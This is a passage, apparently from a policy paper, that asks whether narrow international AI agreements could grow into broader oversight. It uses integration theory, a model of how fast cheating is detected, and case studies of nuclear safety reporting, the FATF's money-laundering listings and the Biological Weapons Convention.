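Both cases reached the Court through a procedure that let any national judge ask it how to read Community law. The national judge then applied the answer, so a government that wanted to ignore the Court had to disobey its own judges too. Burley and Mattli (1993), in *Europe Before the Court*, call the Court the "dark horse" of European integration and argue that it quietly turned the Rome treaty into a constitution. They give a neofunctionalist explanation, in which the people involved advanced integration without needing to want a united Europe. Firms sued because they wanted to win,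 lawyers gained a new field of practice, and lower-court judges gained the power to set aside legislation, which many of them lacked under national law. The judges also presented each step as a technical reading of the treaty, so politicians had little to object to until the precedent was established.

The process had limits even in Europe. Someone had to find it worthwhile to sue, which favoured companies that expected to be in court often and could tolerate losing a case along the way. National judges had to cooperate, and in 1974 West Germany's constitutional court reserved the right to check Community law against the basic rights in the German constitution. Above all, the process needed governments that obeyed their own courts, because an international court cannot work through domestic judges who have no authority over the government.

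No AI agreement gives anyone a comparable way to enforce it in court. If a company that signed the Paris Declaration failed to publish its test findings in the agreed format, a competitor could complain to the press, but no court would hear the case.

### Haas at the International Labour Organization

Haas tested his theory without this machinery in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), his study of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments founded in 1919 to set labour standards. The ILO looked like a favourable case because it had included interest groups from the start, with employers and trade unions voting in its conference alongside governments. Its founders had also counted on trade to create pressure. They wrote into the peace treaty that a nation with inhumane working conditions stands in the way of others that want to improve theirs, because employers with better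 conditions have to compete with those with worse ones.

Haas coded the record of more than forty years of ILO conventions and found few of the effects his theory predicted, according to Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) in *Transformations in World Politics*. Ruggie, Peter Haas, Schmitter and Antje Wiener (2008) give the reasons in their introduction to the reissue of *Beyond the nation state*. Governments, employers and workers had no common set of interests or ideas, which left the ILO's leaders little room. The members could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". Trade competition did not supply the missing pressure either, because each convention binds only the states that ratify it, and a government that ignored one could go on exporting.

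The ILO's supervision of labour standards did expand. It began with state reports, complaints and information gathering, and *ILO at 100* credits several directors general and their staff with adding new procedures. In 1951, after union federations had pressed the United Nations to protect the right to organise, the ILO set up a committee that hears complaints about that right even against governments that have not ratified the relevant conventions. This is a modest case of political and cultivated spillover, since the unions and the staff obtained more authority for the ILO without a shared market. But the committee can only publish findings and recommendations, and its work did not lead governments to give up authority over anything outside labour.

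Haas's negative result is based on one organisation, the ILO. He had planned to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization but left Geneva before he could do the research. The ILO is also unusual, since hardly any other world body gives employers and unions a vote.

He did draw a wider lesson from it. As Ruggie and colleagues summarise it, an international body can solve problems more easily when its task is specific and separable from national power and status. Labour standards were not separable during the Cold War, because the two blocs disagreed about what a free trade union was. Testing a chatbot for anthrax recipes is specific, but it is not separable from national security.

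### Conditions for regions outside Europe

The ILO was a global body with one subject. Haas and his student Schmitter also asked whether regional trade agreements outside Europe would lead to political union. Their *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* (1964) applies the question to Latin America and sets out nine conditions. Nye's *Patterns and Catalysts in Regional Integration* (1965) lists these in three groups: four that exist beforehand, two that the founders settle when they create the union, and three that emerge as it operates. The table below compares the six founders of the European Community with the parties to the AI agreements.

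| Condition | The six in the 1950s | Parties to the AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the members | Three large states, three small, none dominant | The United States and China far ahead in frontier models |
| Rate of transactions beforehand | Heavy trade with one another | Much trade, but without common rules for AI |
| Pluralism | Free parties, unions and business associations | The same in most of them, but not in China |
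| Similar outlook among elites | Close among the governing parties | Close among testing institutes, weak between Washington and Beijing |
| Governments' purposes | Economic gain and peace between France and West Germany | Safety, alongside competition for the lead in AI |
| Powers of the union | A High Authority that could bind firms | No joint body with binding powers |
| Decision-making style | Package deals, often with joint officials as brokers | Voluntary texts that each party must accept |
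| Rate of transactions afterwards | Trade among the six grew fast | Too early to measure |
| Governments' ability to adapt | Mostly good until 1965 | Uncertain; Washington barred AISI's early access to models, then lifted the bar |

The comparison is less damaging to the AI agreements than it looks, because the conditions were not designed for agreements of this type. Schmitter (1969) described them as a way to assess the political consequences of removing barriers to the movement of labour and capital, so they presuppose a market. A low score suggests that AI agreements will not develop as a customs union might, but some other process could still be at work. But the rows on purposes, elites and adaptability matter for any agreement, and the AI agreements do poorly or unevenly on all of them.

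East Africa gave Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, reason to doubt that a shared market would be enough. Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika came out of British rule with a common market, a common currency and jointly run railways and posts, which was more than the six had in 1957. In June 1963 their leaders announced that they would federate within the year, but they never did. Industry and most of the joint services were concentrated around Nairobi, and the governments of Uganda and Tanganyika resented it. In 1964 the three countries negotiated a plan to spread factories more evenly, but they then introduced separate currencies, and a new East African Community, founded in 1967, collapsed ten years later. In his 1965 article Nye observed that none of the three had felt a compelling need to federate for defence, and that where to put a factory can be as sensitive an issue in one region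 as defence is in another.

In *Comparing Common Markets* (1970) Nye revised the list. He kept conditions such as pluralism and similar elites, and added three about governments' perceptions: whether they think the benefits are fairly shared, whether the outside world gives them a pressing reason to cooperate, and whether the drawbacks are small or at least hard to see. These carry over to AI better than the economic conditions do. A government can ask whether joint testing mostly helps American companies, for example, even without a shared market. Outside pressure is harder to find in AI. The six felt a common threat from the Soviet Union, but the two leading AI states regard each other as the threat, and no third party pushes them together. The technology itself could take the place of a common enemy if both governments came to fear it more than losing the lead.

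Niemann and Schmitter, also neofunctionalists, concede that the theory assumes members with developed, diversified economies and democratic governments, and that it cannot explain how integration begins in every setting. But according to Ruggie and colleagues, Haas thought that other political systems could have functional equivalents of pluralist democracy. If so, a market and a court might have equivalents too.

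### Five possible substitutes

One possible replacement is a task that fails unless governments also take on the next one. In Europe the shared market made such failures expensive, as it did with freight rates. Elsewhere the failure itself has to do enough harm for governments to notice. When they value a goal and can see what is missing to reach it, the result is a request for a specific further power. Testing models has gaps of this sort. A test result holds only for the version tested, and a developer can change the model a week later. An institute that wanted its results to stay valid would need notice of changes, and then some way to confirm that the notices were complete, which is already external verification. Similarly, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs domestic reporting rules. The substitute stops working when governments can tolerate the failure. If officials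 use test results only to advise a company, an outdated result does them little harm, and they may prefer it to an argument about access. AI agreements do involve linked tasks, but so far governments have faced few consequences for taking on one without the next.

A body with its own staff and budget could provide some of what the Commission did. It needs a mandate to make proposals and money that no single member can cut off. It can then draft texts, broker compromises and keep track of what previous governments promised. Formal powers may matter less than one would expect. Haas thought that diplomatic bodies could promote integration if their members had the right decision-making habits, and that bodies that looked federal could fail to do so. But staff cannot make members want to cooperate. ILO staff added procedures but could not create shared interests, and Moravcsik argues in *The European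 Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* that international officials were rarely decisive even in the EU.

The Network has little of this substitute. It links national institutes, each of which works for its own government and depends on it for funds. AISI can act as an entrepreneur, as it does when it publishes best practice that it hopes will feed into standards, but other governments will treat it as British. Support for a stronger joint body is also fairly predictable. In the EU, Schmitter observes, smaller states tend to favour giving more authority to common institutions, while insisting on generous voting weights for themselves. Finland and Norway's launch of the Call for Control fits this pattern. They build no frontier models, so the proposal would restrict other countries' companies before theirs.

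Agreements can also penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading in those chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join could lose customers. South Korea, which exported goods that relied on the chemicals, joined in 1992, partly to protect that trade. Members must control something outsiders want and be willing to withhold it even when doing so hurts them too. They then gain new members and better compliance without a court. This fails against an outsider large enough to supply itself or retaliate.

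No existing AI agreement penalizes those who stay out in this way. A company that declined to sign the Paris Declaration kept all its customers, and a government outside the Network can read its published guidance for free. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, but that power comes from its own treaties, not from any agreement with the United States or China. Access to advanced chips would be an obvious incentive, since very few firms can make them. But the United States has used its control of chips to hold back a rival rather than to reward those who accept common rules, which makes an offer of chips in exchange for oversight harder to believe.

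The Montreal case also shows what domestic constituencies can do. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, opposed limits for years. In 1986, expecting the American government to regulate anyway, it came out in favour of international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. A constituency needs a large and concentrated gain to make lobbying worthwhile. It can then keep a government from leaving an agreement, or ask for a wider one, long after the ministers who signed it have left office. In Europe, exporters and farmers did this.

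In AI, the groups that might push for broader oversight are firms that sell testing, insurers that need data on risks, and developers that already test their models and would like their rivals to bear the same expense. Developers are unreliable supporters, because one that favors a common duty to test may oppose outside verification and may sign a voluntary agreement to avoid both. Ruggie and colleagues argue that the neofunctionalist strategy relied on officials and interest groups working out of sight, and that it becomes much less viable once parties campaign on the subject and citizens see winners and losers. Coal and steel officials worked in relative quiet for years, but presidents and newspapers have discussed frontier AI since the first agreements, so supporters of oversight will have to win their arguments in public.

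The remaining substitute is information that makes cheating visible. Schmitter attributes the Commission and the Court partly to distrust, since members who doubt that others will keep agreements need an independent agent to monitor them. He adds that the European members trusted each other not to use force, so they worried less about who gained more. The United States and China lack even that trust, and would need more monitoring than the six founding European members did. With reports and some means of checking them, a state that breaks a promise can expect others to find out soon. This substitute fails when whoever reports chooses what to reveal, when others discover a breach and do nothing, or when the checks would expose secrets worth more than the agreement.

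Current AI reporting would do little to reveal cheating on an agreement. Companies write their own reports for the Hiroshima Process about how they manage risk. If a government secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, those reports would not show it, and an incident channel would reveal the model only if it caused an incident and its owner chose to report it. One reason is that governments have not yet agreed on any restraint that would need monitoring. Of the five substitutes, though, information is closest to what narrow agreements already provide, and there is a well-developed theory of how it could lead to broader oversight.

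### How quickly cheating comes to light

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, set out that theory in *After Hegemony* (1984) to explain why states went on coordinating their economic policies in the 1970s although American dominance, which many scholars thought cooperation required, was declining. He drew on the economics of transaction costs, the effort it takes to find partners, negotiate with them and check on them. States often have a common interest in a deal but hold back because they cannot tell whether the others will keep to it. Institutions can help, even without a court, by supplying information about what members do, setting standards to judge it against, and bringing the same governments back together so often that a reputation for cheating is damaging. Keohane also argued that once states have set up rules and meetings, each additional issue is easier to deal with,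 which gives a narrow agreement some advantage as a starting point for a wider one.

The value of information depends on how fast it arrives. In a hypothetical example, two states agree on a restraint, such as a limit on training certain models. A state that keeps to the deal receives R in every period. A state that secretly breaks it receives a larger amount, T, for each of the L periods it takes the other state to find out. The other state then abandons the deal, and the cheater receives P, which is less than R, in every later period. Future gains count for less than present ones, so each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by d, where d is between 0 and 1.

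Keeping the deal for ever is worth R/(1−d). Cheating is worth T for the first L periods and P for the rest, which adds up to [T(1−d^L) + P·d^L]/(1−d). Compliance pays at least as well when

d^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The left side is the weight on all payoffs after cheating is discovered, and it shrinks as discovery takes longer. The right side is the gain from cheating, T−R, relative to what the cheater loses on discovery, T−P.

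With T=5, R=3, P=1 and d=0.9, the threshold for d^L is 2/4 = 0.5. If discovery takes 10 periods, d^L is 0.35 and the deal fails, because cheating is worth about 36 in total and compliance only 30. If discovery takes 4 periods, d^L is 0.66 and the deal holds, because cheating is worth only about 24. With better reporting, the two states can trust a restraint that neither could have trusted before, even though their goals are the same.

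Suppose AI progress speeds up and the prize for cheating rises to T=9. The threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and a lag of 4 periods is now too long. The table shows how the longest tolerable lag shrinks as the prize grows, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Payoff from cheating, T | Threshold for d^L | Longest lag at which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 7 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
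| 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 15 | 0.86 | 1 period |
| 25 | 0.92 | None |

Once T passes 21, a cheater gains even if it is discovered after a single period, so the agreement can hold only if checks catch a breach before the cheater gains anything. A faster race can weaken the agreement in other ways. If a few months' lead lasted, a cheater would keep some of its advantage after discovery, which would raise P. An increase in P from 1 to 2 while T stays at 5 lifts the threshold to 0.67, just enough for the agreement to fail at a detection lag of 4 periods. If governments expected the race to end soon and so cared less about the distant future, d would fall. At d=0.8, the agreement fails at a lag of 4 even with the original payoffs.

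The other substitutes also affect the formula. Domestic groups that profit from the deal raise R, and a cost for outsiders lowers P if members really expel cheaters. With T=9, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.63, and cooperation can again survive a detection lag of 4. A state could therefore make up for slow detection by making cooperation more rewarding, although no AI agreement yet offers such rewards.

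The model assumes that a breach is certain to be discovered after L periods and that nobody raises a false alarm, but evidence about software is often ambiguous. A state that cannot tell a breach from an accident may abandon a deal that its partner was keeping, or overlook a real breach to avoid that mistake. The model also assumes that the other state will carry out its threat to walk away, even if it would rather renegotiate. It leaves out that information can raise the temptation to breach as well as the risk of being caught, since a report that shows how a rival's AI model works helps its reader catch up.

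Keohane's argument also falls short of the spillover thesis. A shorter lag makes a wider deal feasible, but spillover requires pressure for one, and governments that do not want restraint may never use even excellent information. The pressure would have to come from governments that want a limit, try to police it with existing reports, and find those reports too slow or too easy to falsify. The reporting agreement would then have given them a reason to ask for outside verification.

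In the illustration, whether a new reporting agreement succeeds depends on T as well as on how much it shortens the lag. Cutting the lag from 10 periods to 4 is enough at T=5. But if T reaches 9 while the parties negotiate and set up the agreement, they will have better information than before and still be unable to trust each other with a wider deal.

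## Older reporting and evaluation regimes

Governments signed limited agreements about dangerous activities long before anyone tested a language model. Three are old enough to show what followed: the conventions on reporting nuclear accidents, the peer evaluation of laws against money laundering, and the yearly reports on biological research. Their members did not all share a market, and no court enforced the agreements the way the European Court of Justice enforced the Rome treaty. If spillover happened anyway, one or more of the five possible substitutes must have taken the place of the market and the court.

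### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors civil nuclear energy, called an urgent meeting of experts. Within five weeks experts from 62 countries had drafted one convention on early notification and another on emergency assistance, according to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*. Governments adopted both on 26 September.

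The drafters finished in weeks instead of years partly because the IAEA had been working on the subject for decades. Since 1959 it had kept a plan for helping members after an accident, and in 1967 it circulated model agreements. In 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on mutual assistance and on which events states should report. The guidelines were not binding, and the Soviet government did not follow them. They look like a narrow agreement that led to a stronger one within two years, but the rules became binding because of Chernobyl, and there is little sign that governments had tried to work with the guidelines and found them too weak.

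The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) obliges a state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Every party must keep a contact point open at all hours. The duty to notify applies only when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. For other accidents, a party "may" notify. If a dispute is unresolved after a year, a government can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But any state can opt out of that clause when it joins, and private firms and citizens cannot use it.

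During the Fukushima disaster, standing contact points and trained staff seem to have counted for more than the wording of the legal duty to report. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011, the IAEA's own earthquake centre raised the alarm. The agency reached the Japanese regulator 95 minutes after the earthquake and sent its first message to other governments 45 minutes later. IAEA (2011) records in a footnote that Japan provided its information under the voluntary article and never invoked the assistance convention. The information still reached other governments because the agency runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the conventions. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing will need a definition of an incident, but even the careful definition of 1986 left Japan room to treat a triple meltdown as a matter for voluntary reporting.

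Prevention is an obvious task to add to notification. If functional spillover were at work, officials running the notification system should have found that they could not do their job without common safety rules. That is hard to find in the record, because a warning system can work well even for badly built reactors. In September 1991 an IAEA conference on nuclear safety asked for an international approach covering all aspects of safety, and the agency's members agreed to prepare a treaty. By then, the end of the Cold War had let Western governments see the condition of Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe. Los Angeles Times (1994) describes the treaty as an effort to extend Western safety practices to those plants. A presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator, CNSC (2026), still calls it a response to Chernobyl. The accident and the opening of Eastern Europe therefore explain the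 demand for a treaty better than the notification convention does.

The IAEA's staff did shape the Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety*, government experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994, working from texts that the agency's secretariat had annotated. They took most of the obligations from a document on safety fundamentals that an IAEA advisory group had drafted. This is a mild form of cultivated spillover, because the agency supplied the content but governments decided how much authority to give it, which was very little. *Nuclear Safety*, the US General Accounting Office's 1993 report on the talks, found that most countries' representatives opposed enforcement by a body such as the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times reported that the negotiators removed every provision that would have let the agency inspect or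 close a reactor.

Delegates from 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in 1996. It obliges each party to keep an independent regulator, to license its plants, and to upgrade unsafe ones or plan to shut them down. Each government decides how soon a shutdown is practical. About every three years, each party submits a report on how it meets these obligations, and the other parties read it, send written questions and discuss it in groups. The negotiators wanted the convention to have an "incentive character", with peer review encouraging states to improve.

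The convention also led to a 1997 treaty on radioactive waste. Governments had planned this apparent spillover from power plants to the waste they produce, as the founders of the coal and steel treaty had planned for rail freight. The General Accounting Office had found that most representatives wanted a wider scope from the start. The experts limited the 1994 text to civil power plants on the understanding that governments would negotiate on waste next, and they wrote that promise into the preamble.

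The Fukushima accident also exposed a defect in the convention's peer reviews. In 2010 Japan had told the other parties that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention, but Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, judges that Japan fell short of the provisions on independent regulation and plant siting. The reviewers had only Japan's own report and no power to make it change anything. Right after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA standards and reviews compulsory, and the IAEA made similar proposals. China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The proposals are the best evidence of spillover pressure in the nuclear case, though it took a disaster to prompt them.

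In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment, which would have required new plants to be built to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land and would have applied the same objective to existing plants. In April 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on it. A working group met eight times, and the parties decided to proceed by consensus, which allowed any party to block the amendment. The conference met for one day in February 2015, and the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the parties could not agree on the amendment. They adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

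The countries' positions followed their costs quite closely. European governments had for years made their operators upgrade old plants, so the amendment would have required little more of them. The United States had relied on cheaper measures, and American experts accepted that many older units might have to close if the convention required major rebuilding. Reactor builders lobbied their governments to keep the new rules from favouring a competitor's design. Diplomats told Reuters that Russia also opposed the amendment, although it had asked for compulsory standards four years earlier (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Moravcsik's account of bargaining predicts most of this. The amendment's supporters wanted to require what they already did at home, and nobody in the opposing countries stood to gain enough to lobby for it.

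Opponents also argued that an amendment could take many years to enter into force, because three-quarters of the convention's parties must ratify it. A 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft, was still not in force when the conference met. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, feared that states would split into two groups following different rules.

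The Declaration repeats the Swiss objectives for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It has no legal force, but it changed the reviews because the parties agreed to report on these principles from then on and to examine each other's technical standards. ENSI, the Swiss regulator, called the outcome a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Its director, Hans Wanner, complained that the opposition had been "mainly politically motivated". The French regulator considered the outcome a setback because it created no new legal obligations for states.

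Membership of the Convention on Nuclear Safety grew from 77 parties in 2015 to 98 in April 2026, but participation is weaker than that suggests. According to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026), 13 of the 98 sent no report to the latest review meeting and 11 sent theirs late. A third asked no written questions. The others asked 5,481, so the active countries still put a lot of work into the reviews.

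After four decades, the regime has progressed to requiring states to submit reports, which other governments review. This falls short of outside verification because the reviewers have no right to inspect plants.

### Money laundering

In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 countries, worried about drug money passing through banks, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Its 16 members were the G7, eight other rich countries and the European Commission. They signed no treaty but worked under a mandate they had to keep renewing, supported by a small secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. In April 1990 the FATF issued forty recommendations, including that each member make laundering drug proceeds a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and permit or require banks to report suspicious transactions.

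The FATF's recommendations were not legally binding, but members agreed to let other members evaluate them. In what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation, a team of officials and experts from other member countries visits, interviews regulators, police and bankers, and writes a report that all the members discuss. These evaluators got far better access than the nuclear reviewers did, perhaps because banking regulators have less to keep secret than reactor operators.

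The FATF soon used its evaluations to press members that lagged behind. Turkey had still not made money laundering a crime in 1996, so the FATF asked banks to take special care over business with Turkish clients, and the Turkish parliament passed a law within about two months. In February 2000 the FATF threatened to suspend Austria, which allowed its residents to hold anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. Members had learned from evaluating one another that a bad report alone might change nothing, so in both cases they added a penalty, which gave the process more authority without a new treaty.

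Countries outside the FATF posed a larger problem. As laundering money in Frankfurt or New York became harder, it became more attractive to send the money through a country with no checks on its origin and bring it back looking clean. Members could not do the job they had agreed to do while other jurisdictions offered a way round it. The unfinished task was the legislation of small island states, as freight rates had been in Europe. FATF members began work on these countries in 1998 and published 25 criteria for calling a jurisdiction non-cooperative in February 2000. In June they named the first 15, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines, Panama and the Cayman Islands.

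In August 1999 a scandal broke over billions of dollars of Russian money in accounts at the Bank of New York. It strengthened support for the list but cannot have been the original cause, because the work had begun the year before. The G7 governments also had other reasons, including tax, for wanting action against offshore centres. Even so, the case for functional spillover is stronger here than anywhere in the nuclear history, because the members met an obstacle to their goal and chose an extension that removed the obstacle.

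When the FATF listed a country, it told every bank in its member countries to treat business with that country as risky, which made a listing harder for a government to ignore than a critical report. Banks asked for more documents, delayed payments or dropped clients because they feared their own regulators, so the FATF did not have to fine anybody. If a listed country did nothing, the members could agree on stronger countermeasures, as they did against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. The FATF examined 47 countries and territories in two rounds and listed 23. By October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough for the FATF to remove them.

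Researchers disagree about how much money a listing costs a country. Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, examined banking investment in and out of a large group of tax havens around the time of the early lists and found no substantial and consistent effect. Later studies of the lists that the FATF has published since 2010 tend to find one. The FATF has a "blacklist" of countries against which it calls for countermeasures and a "grey list" of countries that have promised reforms. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. They found that countries on the grey list received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

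The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), in which Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 and other inflows by 3.6. They estimated each figure separately, so the parts do not add up to the total. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which put off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose control variables from a large set, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

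The evidence that FATF listing changes laws is clearer. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that criminalized terrorist financing, and traced the effect to banks moving resources away from listed states. In a 2022 review of its own standards, the FATF rated 76 per cent of countries satisfactory on their laws and formal arrangements, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but found that results in practice lagged well behind.

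Listing also met resistance. When the IMF and the World Bank began assessing countries against the FATF's standards in 2002, many of their members objected to a process in which rich countries judged others, and the FATF stopped adding names to its list. The FATF lost authority while its subject matter was growing. The G20 governments reversed this loss after the financial crisis, when they asked the FATF for a public list of high-risk countries by February 2010.

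The FATF has taken on three large subjects since 2000, each for a different reason. It added eight recommendations on terrorist financing at a special meeting in October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. The attacks were clearly the cause. A UN treaty on the same subject had been open since 2000, but only four states had ratified it before the attacks. The FATF's existence determined who would write the new standards and how its members would check them, so it influenced their design.

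The FATF next took up proliferation financing, meaning money for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, after the UN Security Council imposed financial sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006. In 2012 it added a recommendation that countries apply such sanctions without delay. In this case the demand came from the Security Council, and the FATF provided a way to check whether countries complied.

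The extension of the FATF's rules to virtual assets such as Bitcoin is closer to the spillover that the theory describes. Once banks had to identify their customers, exchanges that did not identify theirs became useful places to move money. The FATF issued guidance in 2015, changed its recommendations in 2018 and in 2019 required exchanges to pass on the names of senders and recipients, as banks do for wire transfers. The G20 had asked for clarity, but the problem was a gap in the existing rules, and the officials who enforced those rules dealt with it.

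The FATF fits the description of a regime without a shared market or a court only somewhat loosely. Eight of its fifteen founding countries belonged to the European Community, which turned several of the FATF's recommendations into binding law through a 1991 directive. After the 2001 attacks, the Security Council required all UN members to criminalize terrorist financing. Some of the FATF's success therefore depends on legal systems that others had built. But neither the directive nor the Security Council's requirement bound Nauru or Panama in 2000, when the FATF's listings began to work.

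The FATF regime has reached outside verification, and its penalty has nearly the same effect as a power of restriction. It has been much harder on small countries than on large ones. Evaluators found in 2006 and again in 2016 that the United States did not properly identify the real owners of companies registered there, but the FATF never listed it. Congress did not pass a law to address the problem until 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

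### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it assigns no one to check compliance. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a weapons plant. At a review conference in September 1986, the parties agreed to submit yearly reports to reduce such suspicions.

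Under the Biological Weapons Convention's "confidence-building measures", states agreed to list their high-security laboratories, report unusual outbreaks of disease and encourage their scientists to publish and to meet colleagues abroad. In 1991 they added reporting on defence research, vaccine factories, national legislation and past weapons programmes. Reporting is a political commitment, and states face no penalty for failing to do it. Nobody verifies the reports, and for most of their history states parties have circulated them only among themselves.

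Fewer than 20 states reported in the first round, in 1987. About 70 reported around 2010, and the number reached roughly half of the parties only in the early 2020s. This slow growth suggests that governments came to see reporting as a courtesy but saw little harm in not reporting.

The Soviet Union was among the states that reported from the start, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention came into force in 1975. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count this as a failure of self-reporting because defectors exposed the breach, not the convention. The model of detection lags allowed a lag of six periods when the temptation to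 cheat was mildest. If a period is a year, it took more than twice that long after the convention came into force for Western governments to get a detailed account of the Soviet programme.

The failure did lead to demands for verification. In 1991 the parties asked a group of government scientists to study possible methods, and the group assessed 21. From 1995 a second group negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. Several of the declarations built on the yearly reports and covered the same subjects. But much of the demand for verification came from events outside the reporting system: the defectors, the discovery of Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, and the talks on chemical weapons, which were about to produce a treaty with inspections.

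In July 2001, the United States rejected a nearly finished protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues also stress the concern about proprietary information. That autumn, letters containing anthrax sent to American politicians and journalists killed five people. Even after this attack, about as strong a shock as one can imagine for this subject, the US government proposed in December to end the negotiations, and they never resumed.

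The chemical weapons treaty signed in 1993 gave a new organisation the right to send inspectors to any member, and its negotiators had not first spent years on a multilateral system of voluntary reports. Chemical companies had helped to design the inspections and wanted their products free of suspicion. American drug and biotechnology firms, by contrast, feared that inspectors would take trade secrets, and a vial of bacteria is far easier to hide than a nerve-gas plant. The attitude of domestic industry and the ease of checking compliance explain the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties better than any earlier agreement does.

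After 2001 the parties went back to meetings and exchanges of expertise. They created a three-person support unit in 2006, and in 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics. The group ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the start of its August 2026 session, the group had spent 50 working days on matters of substance (CBW Events, 2026). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress that month on a body to review scientific developments, while controls on the transfer of materials and technology remained deeply contested. The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 will take up any recommendations from the group.

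The convention now has 189 parties, nearly every state. Forty years after the first agreement on reports, the reporting system still does not require any party to accept a visit. The reports follow a standard form, which is a common method of a sort, but oversight remains an exchange of information.

### What the comparison can and cannot support

| | Nuclear accidents and safety | Money laundering | Biological weapons |
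|---|---|---|---|
| Task that fails without the next one | Weak: warnings work without safety rules | Strong: money moves to countries without rules | Present: nobody can check the reports, but governments tolerate it |
| Joint body with staff | IAEA secretariat, which drafted texts | Small secretariat; members supply the evaluators | None until 2006, then three people |
| Penalty for outsiders or laggards | None | Listing, from 2000 | None |
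| Domestic groups that gain | Reactor builders and operators, divided by cost | Banks in listed countries that want access to foreign banks | Few; American drug firms feared inspections |
| Information that exposes cheating | Written reports, read by other governments | Visits by evaluators | Self-reports; defectors exposed the main breach |
| Main shocks | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 | Attacks of September 2001 | Soviet disclosures, 1989–92; anthrax letters, 2001 |
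| Steps that the earlier agreement helped cause | Demand for compulsory reviews in 2011, which failed | Listing; virtual assets | Part of the demand for a protocol, which failed |
| Level reached | Duty to report | Outside verification | Exchanging information |

All three regimes produced some pressure for stronger oversight, and in each the pressure came from a defect that members could point to, but it led to more authority only in the FATF. The FATF had the strongest link between tasks and was the only one with a penalty, which may help explain the result. Having a staffed body made less difference than one might expect, since the IAEA had far more staff than the FATF but got less out of its members. Shocks had mixed effects. They led to binding notification rules in 1986 and new standards on terrorist financing in 2001, but not to compulsory nuclear reviews after Fukushima or a biological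 weapons protocol after the anthrax letters.

However, the regimes also differ in whom the stronger rules targeted, which the substitutes do not capture. The FATF's founders included most of the world's main financial centres, and they aimed the penalty mostly at small countries that depended on those centres. In the other two cases, the stronger rules would have fallen on the United States, China or Russia. Listing may have worked because of its design or because powerful countries were imposing rules on weak ones, and three cases are too few to tell which. The American record on company ownership favours the second explanation. This matters for AI because the companies at the frontier are in the United States and China, which no club of other governments could easily list.

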